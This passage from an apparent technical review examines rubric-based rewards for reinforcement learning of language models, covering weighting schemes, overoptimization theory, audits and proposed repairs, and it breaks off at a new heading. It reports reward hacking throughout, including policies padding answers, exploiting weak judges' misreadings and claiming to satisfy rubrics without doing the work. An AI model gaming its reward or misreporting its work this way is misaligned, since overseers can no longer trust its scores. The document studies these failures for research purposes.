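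The choice of criteria affected accuracy far more than the weights did. When GPT-4o wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, without sample answers, its accuracy on JudgeBench was 42.9%, compared with 55.6% without a rubric. Better criteria with equal weights raised the 42.9% by 27 percentage points, and the best weights added another 3.3.

### Weights that follow the current answers

DIVA (short for "discriminative variance weighting"), a method from Cook and colleagues, recalculates the weights for each group of answers, giving more weight to criteria whose scores vary more across the group.

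A plain sum already gives more influence to criteria whose results vary more across answers, and weighting each criterion in proportion to its variance would strengthen this tendency. Under equal weights, a criterion that half the answers meet has 1.5 times the influence of one that an eighth of them meet. Variance weighting would raise this to about 3.5 times.

Variance can also come from the judge's mistakes, and DIVA then gives more weight to a criterion because the judge is unreliable on it. Yazdani and colleagues simulated such mistakes by flipping some of the verdicts on 30% of the criteria. They then compared the resulting GRPO advantages with those from the correct verdicts and equal weights, on a similarity scale where 100 means the same direction. At a medium level of errors, equal weights scored 35 to 50 on the four datasets, assigned points 30 to 48, and DIVA 24 to 39. The comparison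 favours equal weights because the target also uses them. But DIVA scored at least 94 without any errors, so the choice of target explains only part of the 10 to 12 points by which it trailed equal weights.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues' own method, Rubric Response Theory, replaces the sum with a model from educational testing. Examiners use item response theory to estimate a student's ability from the questions the student got right, allowing for how hard each one was. In the rubric version, an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

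$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts $G_{ij}$ (1 for met, 0 for failed), assuming that quality is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$:

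$$\hat{z}_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Big(G_{ij}\log P_j(z) + (1-G_{ij})\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Suppose a rubric has two criteria with difficulties of 0 and 1, and $a_1 = a_2 = \sigma = 1$. An answer that meets only the harder criterion gets a reward of 0.30, and one that meets only the easier criterion gets 0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both answers the same reward. Meeting one criterion can still offset missing another, because each additional criterion met raises the reward. If a logistic function replaced $\Phi$, the answers would rank exactly as they do under a weighted sum with weights $a_j$.

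A criterion's difficulty and discrimination don't measure its importance. A criterion can be hard to meet because it asks for an unusual detail that few readers need, and the formula doesn't include the harm a failure might cause.

The training comparison used Qwen3.5-4B, with one run per reward. The table gives the share of the rubric's assigned points that each policy earned, averaged over four datasets. POW3R, another method that adapts to the current answers, adjusts human-assigned weights according to how much the verdicts vary.

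| Reward | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| No training | 70.0% |
| Sum with assigned points | 73.8% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Item response, difficulty from observed pass rates | 73.8–73.9% |
| Item response, frozen network | 75.2% |
| Item response, network updated during training | 75.5% |

On Qwen3.5-4B, the best version beat assigned points by 1.7 points, on a measure that itself uses the assigned points. The advantage did not carry over to other policies. In the share of criteria met, the method was 0.2 points behind assigned points on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. The item response formula gave almost no benefit when the difficulties came from observed pass rates, so most of the gain on Qwen3.5-4B seems to depend on the network's predictions.

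RubricBench is the only one of the four datasets that allows a direct comparison with equal weights, because all its criteria are worth one point. On it, the policy met 77.0% of criteria after training on the plain sum and 77.9% after training with the frozen network. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.9-point gap could easily be chance.

In the test with flipped verdicts, which concentrated the errors on a few criteria, the item response reward stayed 3 to 7 points closer to the correct advantages than equal weights did. Equal weights did slightly better when Yazdani and colleagues spread the errors evenly over all criteria, and also when the judge was too lenient towards longer answers.

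The model also assumes that, once the quality of an answer is known, the verdict on one criterion gives no further information about the verdict on another. Near-duplicate criteria violate this assumption, and the paper found remaining dependence most often between criteria with similar wording. The model would therefore count the two items on warmth in the fever example as separate evidence of quality, much as a plain sum does.

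## Theory: what optimization does to a sum of criteria

The weighting methods in the last section rank existing answers. Training then replaces those answers with new ones that score higher, and the old relationship between score and quality may not hold for the new answers. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so length can predict quality among existing answers, but a policy can learn to pad its answers, making them longer without adding information.

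### Equal points, unequal effort

The author of a rubric decides how many points each criterion is worth, but how hard it is to meet depends on the policy. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns as much as a reminder to drink enough water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy often gets wrong, while the reminder costs it almost nothing. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, the expected reward for $k$ equally weighted criteria is

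$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Raising any $p_i$ by 0.1 adds the same amount to the sum, so training tends to raise the easiest ones. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and doesn't prove that training must have this result.

In a toy model, a separate parameter $\theta_i$ controls the probability $p_i = \sigma(\theta_i)$ that the policy meets each criterion. The expected reward rises with $\theta_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)/k$, which is 12 times as high for a criterion the policy meets 40% of the time as for one it meets 2% of the time. But the rate shrinks as the easy criterion approaches 100%, while the policy keeps improving slowly on the hard one. With enough training, the policy would learn both, so unequal difficulty alone explains only a delay. For the policy to get worse on an important criterion, meeting it has to conflict with meeting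 the others, for instance because a long list of extra advice buries the main recommendation.

Now suppose that a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One is decisive and accounts for half of an answer's true quality, while the average of the other nine accounts for the other half. Training improves the nine easy ones at the expense of the decisive one:

| | Before training | After training |
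|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the decisive criterion | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of meeting each easy criterion | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| True quality | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The fall in the decisive criterion lowers the reward by only 0.03, and a rise of 0.033 in each of the other nine is enough to offset that. To make up for the loss in true quality, they would have to rise by 0.3 each. Any rise between those two figures increases the reward while the answers get worse. In this example, the reward would have fallen if the decisive criterion had counted more than six times as much as each of the others.

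A check on the original answers could easily have missed the problem. If every pair of criteria correlated at 0.5 across those answers, the equally weighted total would have had a correlation of about 0.93 with true quality.

### How criteria come to compete

Training can turn positive correlations between criteria into negative ones by making nearly all answers careful. Let $a$ be an answer's general care and $u$ the extent to which it favours the first of two criteria over the second. If the scores on the criteria are $a+u$ and $a-u$, and $a$ and $u$ are uncorrelated, the two scores correlate at

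$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

When the variance in care is three times the variance in emphasis, the correlation is 0.5. If training cuts the variance in care to a ninth and leaves emphasis alone, the correlation becomes −0.5. With true weights of 3 and 1, the agreement between equal and true weights falls from 0.96 to 0.76, as in the earlier two-cue calculation. McClelland described the same effect among applicants after a committee drops the clearly weaker ones.

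*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a conflict between two rewards that programs can check, so a judge's errors can't explain it. Models solving mathematics problems earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped at first. On problems from AIME, a hard competition, the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers before training with GRPO and 2.1% after, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on MATH and one percentage point on AMC, two easier sets, so the criteria seem to have conflicted mainly on problems that need long solutions.

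Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues then gave the length point only to correct answers, which raised AIME accuracy to 53.3%, though 29.2% of answers now exceeded the limit. With the same condition on the length point, their own method, which standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, reached 57.7% accuracy, with 12.3% of answers over the limit.

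### Paying for several tasks at once

Economists had studied the same conflict in pay schemes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who sees only noisy measures of the results. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the measures, much like a checklist reward. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

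If a worker cares only about how much total effort they make, not how it is divided, they will work on both of two tasks only if a little more effort earns the same on each. Otherwise they will put all their effort into the better-paid one. When the employer can't measure one task, its rate of pay is zero, so the other rate must also be zero if both tasks are to get done. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but can't be measured, though punctuality can. The best linear contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

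The conclusion is weaker when the tasks are less interchangeable. If the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the first is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on each task, $C_{22}$ measures how fast the cost of extra effort on the second task rises, and $C_{12}$ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The best rate is lower when the tasks compete ($C_{12}$ is positive) and higher when practice at one makes the other easier ($C_{12}$ is negative). Rewarding a measurable criterion is therefore a good idea if the policy meets it by getting better at the whole task.

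A language model doesn't dislike work or risk, so the analogy is loose. Its scarce resources are answer length, model capacity and training steps. Leaving the policy as it is comes closest to a fixed wage, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model resembles a weak bonus.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI directly. They assume that a policy with limited resources behaves as if it gave each quality $i$ the weight

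$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

where $w_i$ is its true importance, $r_i$ its weight in the reward (zero if the reward omits it) and $\lambda$ the reward's influence on behaviour. Omitted qualities get too little effort, and so can measured ones with too small a weight. In the ten-criterion example, suppose that performance on each criterion grows with the square root of effort. The best allocation would spend 90% of the effort on the decisive criterion. With equal weights and $\lambda = 0.8$, it gets 30%.

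Wang and Huang prove only that the policy falls short of the best possible allocation, though they call reward hacking inevitable. The policy may still improve on the untrained model. Their claim that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever $r_i$ exceeds $w_i$ doesn't follow, because another quality whose weight is even more inflated can draw effort away from it.

### When people try to beat the scoring rule

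Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, reach a conclusion more favourable to sums. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and homework grades, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the corresponding grade only. Each shortcut then raises its grade more than studying does. But if the final mark is the sum of the two grades, an hour of study adds 4 points to it, while either shortcut adds 3. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither grade has more than twice the weight of the other.

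If an hour of either shortcut added 5 points, the student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same grades and have 12 minutes left. No rule that gives higher marks for higher grades could then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that if any such rule can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum with suitable weights can too. By this argument, criteria that one real skill satisfies together are a good basis for a reward. But if shortcuts take little enough effort, combining the same criteria differently can't help, and the criteria have to change.

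To choose the right weights, the evaluator must know how much effort the student has available and how quickly that effort raises scores. For a policy, both would change during training. The theorem also assumes that scores rise smoothly with effort, whereas a yes-or-no criterion jumps from 0 to 1. The rewards in *GDPO* also jump, which may be why a conditional reward worked better than the weights Liu and colleagues tried.

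### Qualities that no criterion mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed rewards that count only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. In their model, a resource limit stops all the attributes from growing at once. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for one that the reward counts.

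In their example, the designers of a recommender system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the reward counts only the first two. Shifting resources to those two initially raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four equal 5. If the shift continues until the last two reach zero, the first two are at 7.1 each and the total has fallen to 14.1.

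A second theorem gives conditions for a much larger loss. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of well-being, if that attribute's minimum is low enough, optimization eventually reduces the person's well-being below that level, whichever attributes the reward includes.

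A yes-or-no checklist is safer than the rewards in this model in one respect, because it has a maximum. Once an answer meets every criterion, sacrificing something else earns no more reward. But policies often remain far from that maximum. In Yazdani and colleagues' comparison, the trained policies earned only about three-quarters of the points. Checking the listed criteria carefully also does not protect the unlisted ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a policy that won under the rubric and lost under rubric-free judgment even with strong judges.

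Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can keep gaining by regularly changing the reward to count the attributes that currently matter most. This requires an optimizer that wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. Updating a checklist reward this way would mean rewriting the rubric as the policy changes.

### Holistic judges as targets

Holistic rewards fail under optimization too, and researchers measured this before checklists became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores. The gold reward rose at first and later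 fell, following

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A penalty on divergence only had the effect of stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

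Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, selecting for higher scores still raises quality, by half as much as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

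Psychologists found that formulas beat experts at prediction largely because the experts were inconsistent. In training, a judge model's random inconsistency partly averages out over thousands of answers, while a mistake in a formula's weights pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. A formula therefore gains less from its consistency in training than in prediction, and loses more from wrong weights. A holistic judge that consistently prefers longer answers does the same kind of damage.

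Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) observed it in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't eliminate it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a case where a judge model repeatedly evaluated another model's output, and the judge's scores kept rising while the true quality fell.

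Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Letting the policy move much further than $\log M$ therefore risks over-optimization without offering more gain. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gain closely, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and didn't train a policy. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that, apart from trivial cases, a reward is completely safe to optimize only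 if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective. Neither a checklist nor a holistic judge is likely to meet that standard.

A developer can notice the damage more easily with a checklist than with a holistic score. In the ten-criterion example, the total rises, but the separate verdicts show the decisive criterion falling from 0.5 to 0.2. A holistic score has no separate verdicts, so the developer needs another test to find a bias towards length or a confident style, such as having the judge score the same answer again with padding added.

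## Audits of models trained on checklists, and the repairs tried

A developer can spot this kind of damage in the separate verdicts only if the verdicts are correct and the rubric covers what matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues checked these two conditions separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

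A panel of more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in each field.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the training judge's errors by giving the panel the same answers, criteria and formula, so that only the verdicts could differ. They looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel compare the trained and untrained models with and without it. If capable judges choose the trained model when they apply the rubric and the untrained one when they don't, the rubric probably omits something important.

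### What a weak judge lets through

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as failed at the previous check. Their "exploitation rate" is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}(t)\,J_{ik}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}(t)}$$

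Here $N_{ik}$ is 1 if criterion $k$ for prompt $i$ newly earns credit, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the new credits total 50 points and the panel unanimously rejects credits totaling 20 points, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under the weak judge. Their rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

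Because the rate is a share of new credits, it can also rise when real improvements become rarer. Other measures suggest that the policy trained with the weak judge lost part of its progress but didn't collapse. In medicine, the panel's score for this policy's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and ended at 0.36. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer relying on them would have seen no reason to stop training.

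A model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from all four runs by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In 35%, the judge read into the answer something the answer never stated, and in 29%, the answer covered the right topic without making the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both.

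*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which the policy increasingly asserted that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. The judge could still give such answers high scores. By step 600 of one run, all eight answers received full marks in 41% of groups, so the rubric gave GRPO no signal on those prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop without a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer then compares the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers without the rubric ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$) and with it ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$):

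$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\big]$$

As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it is given the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's score had a correlation of at least 0.91 and peaked within 100 steps of each other.

Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubrics. This was about twice the score reached without the rubrics at any stage of training with the weak judge. Many criteria state the fact a response needs to include, so the score partly measures copying. Still, the result suggests that much of the policy's shortfall comes from not being told what the rubric's author wanted included.

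### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The policy trained with the strong judge did badly in the second test. On 500 medical prompts, the panel of three models preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time without it. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
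|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The result was closer in science, where the policy trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against its starting point. In both subjects, the overall rating fell more than twice as far for the policy trained with the weak judge as for the one trained with the strong judge.

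Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics specify too much about what to include and too little about what to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. In their 500 medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content.

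During training, the policy's score on the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The score for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, as one would expect if training favours criteria that take little effort. The score for specific facts rose less, from 21.1% to 33.7%, but they carry half the weight, so they supplied nearly half of the total gain.

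This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics or on rubrics with more penalties, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the effect to the sum instead. They also trained only once per setting, so the size of the effect could change with another run.

The gap was smaller when the same trained model answered prompts from HealthBench. Both methods produced a majority winner on 718 of these prompts, and the rubric-free judges chose the untrained model on 57% of them. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, where presence criteria have 76% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so their balance can't explain the ratings. A more likely reason is that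 the answers grew less on these prompts, to about 3,400 characters.

### Whether to trust the rubric-free judges

Nobody checked the rubric-free verdicts against human ones. The audit used human labels only to check verdicts on single criteria, with about 3,200 expert labels in each subject. Against these labels, the panel's members had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81 out of 100. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The graded answers came from GPT-4 models, so this check doesn't cover text shaped by reinforcement learning.

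The rubric-free judges also had more guidance than their name suggests, because they rated the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score. Two of these, conciseness and relevance, directly penalize padding. The correctness rating depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer with one false claim among 10 therefore gets a higher correctness rating than one with three among 30, although a tenth of the claims in each are false.

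This matters because the trained model's answers contained many more claims. As a prompt's score on presence criteria rose during training, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise too (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01). The judges also had instructions to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A patient might well agree with that rule, but it contributed to the result.

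Model judges usually favor longer answers, yet here three judges from different companies chose the shorter ones. The audit is convincing evidence that the answers became bloated, but weaker evidence that they became worse overall for human readers. It also includes no policy trained on a holistic reward, so it can't show that such a reward would have done less harm.

Human experts judged a different model more favourably. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using ten criteria per goal that a model had extracted from a published paper. In 225 hours of evaluation, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the criteria. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the untrained model, so a checklist can help even when the judge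 is no more capable than the model being trained.

Two features of this reward discouraged padding. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues strictly limited plan length but let the model reason at any length beforehand. A criterion also counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, which cover overlooked flaws, vagueness and unnecessary cost. The experts judged only the policy trained with both features, so we don't know what they would have preferred without these features.

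A length penalty also worked in *Judging the Judges*. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with GPT-OSS-120B as its judge, the share of answers reaching a cap of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a penalty cut the average answer from about 3,900 characters to 1,800, and the HealthBench score was slightly higher (31.4% with the penalty, 29.6% without). These judges read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so answers can grow longer even when the reward is not an explicit sum of criterion scores.

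### Dropping criteria at random

Mahmoud and colleagues' audit measured the damage but did not try to repair it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a repair that needs no extra judge calls. At each training step, they left a random part of the rubric out of the reward, keeping at least three criteria. All answers in a GRPO group lost the same criteria, because otherwise GRPO would have compared answers scored on different lists.

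On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being left out, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by a factor of $1-f$, whichever criteria produced it. What changes is the noise, whose variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Suppose that one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria left out, both have an expected lead of 2, but its standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and they haven't shown that it explains their results.

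They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on HealthBench's Hard subset or ResearchQA, using those benchmarks' own rubrics. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout, best | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late |
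|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the scores rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy lost 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. In every row, stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a better policy than continuing until late in training with dropout. Finding the peak requires occasional grading by a better judge, which costs 20 times as much per token, or perhaps a signal such as Mahmoud and colleagues' $\Delta$.

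The gains in medicine may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, but the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the single run without dropout. The gains in science are larger and appear at all three sizes, so they are more convincing.

Dropout works less well when two criteria reward the same thing, because one of them is often kept. If each has an even chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. "Block Dropout" groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a unit, so both are dropped half the time. Yang and colleagues report that it raised late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical setting, which was run twice, and compares only the later run of each method. Averaging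 both runs reduces the gain to about 0.9 points.

They also tested a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary within the group. In medicine, its late average was 27.0, lower than the plain sum's 28.2. One possible reason is that verdicts vary on the criteria a policy is learning to game, so the method gives those criteria more weight.

These experiments show that dropout reduces a policy's reliance on the training judge's mistakes. Because both judges scored answers with rubrics, the results can't show whether dropout also helps with faults that no criterion covers.

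### Balancing the dimensions

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, looked at which parts of the rubric score rise and which fall. They grouped the criteria for general chat into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. As the total rose, the score for communication style stagnated, and the score on criteria that asked for conciseness fell steadily. So a policy can get worse on a quality that the rubric lists if the criteria for it carry little weight, as in the earlier example with ten criteria.

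Their repair standardizes each dimension's score within the GRPO group before averaging:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{d \in S}\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $S$ is the set of dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, $r_{i,d}$ is answer $i$'s score on dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that dimension. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria on content and one on conciseness. A long answer meets seven content criteria, and a short one meets five and is concise. A plain sum favours the long answer by 7 to 6. If these two answers form the whole group, they tie after standardizing, because each leads on one dimension by the same amount.

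Averaging the two dimension scores without standardizing them would give the short answer 0.81 and the long one 0.44, because a dimension with a single yes-or-no criterion can only score 0 or 1. Xia and colleagues tested this average on chat, and it did worse than the plain sum (64.8% against 67.4% on Arena-Hard). As with the psychologists' equal weights, the scores have to be on a common scale before they are averaged.

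The table gives late averages for Qwen3-4B, trained with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond don't use rubrics.

| Reward | Arena-Hard v2.0 | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
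| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing scored highest on three of the four benchmarks and tied with dropout for first on HealthBench. The medical rubrics already spread their weight more evenly across dimensions, which left less to correct. Balanced training also led to shorter answers on Arena-Hard, at about 4,500 characters by step 600 compared with 5,200 for the plain sum.

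The method treats every dimension in the rubric as equally important, however many criteria it has and whatever their weights. This helps with conciseness, which the plain sum underweighted, but it would also let one minor criterion about tone count as much as all the medical facts together. Choosing the dimensions is therefore another way of setting weights, and Xia and colleagues chose the dimensions by hand.

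With the plain sum, the late average on ResearchQA in this experiment was within half a point of its peak, while the 4B policy in *Rubric Dropout* lost more than 20 points on the same benchmark. The two experiments used different training data and evaluation settings, but they also used different judges, and a better judge than GPT-4o-mini may have prevented much of the collapse. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong judges is consistent with this explanation.

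### Adding an overall preference

Balancing can't help with qualities that a rubric leaves out altogether. Xia and colleagues therefore added a holistic score from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. They tested this only on chat:

| Reward | Arena-Hard v2.0, late average |
|---|---|
| Weighted rubric sum | 67.4 |
| Balanced rubric dimensions | 72.5 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric sum plus preference score | 78.1 |
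| Rubric dimensions plus the new part of the preference score | 79.6 |

The last method keeps only the part of the preference score that the rubric can't predict. If $v$ is an answer's preference score and $\hat{v}$ is the best linear prediction of it from the rubric dimensions, the extra reward is

$$u = \frac{v - \hat{v}}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the remainder. This stops the combined reward from paying twice for a quality that both scores measure. The method removes overlap among the rubric dimensions in the same way.

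The preference score alone beat the plain rubric sum by 9.7 points and the balanced one by 4.6. This clear win for a holistic reward is consistent with Skywork's lead over RLCF on general chat. Arena-Hard measures overall preference, so it suits a model trained to predict preferences. The rubric still helped, since both combined rewards beat the preference score alone, by 1.0 and 2.5 points. Xia and colleagues had no specialist preference model to test in medicine and science, so we don't know whether the combination would work there.

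### Attacking the rubric before training

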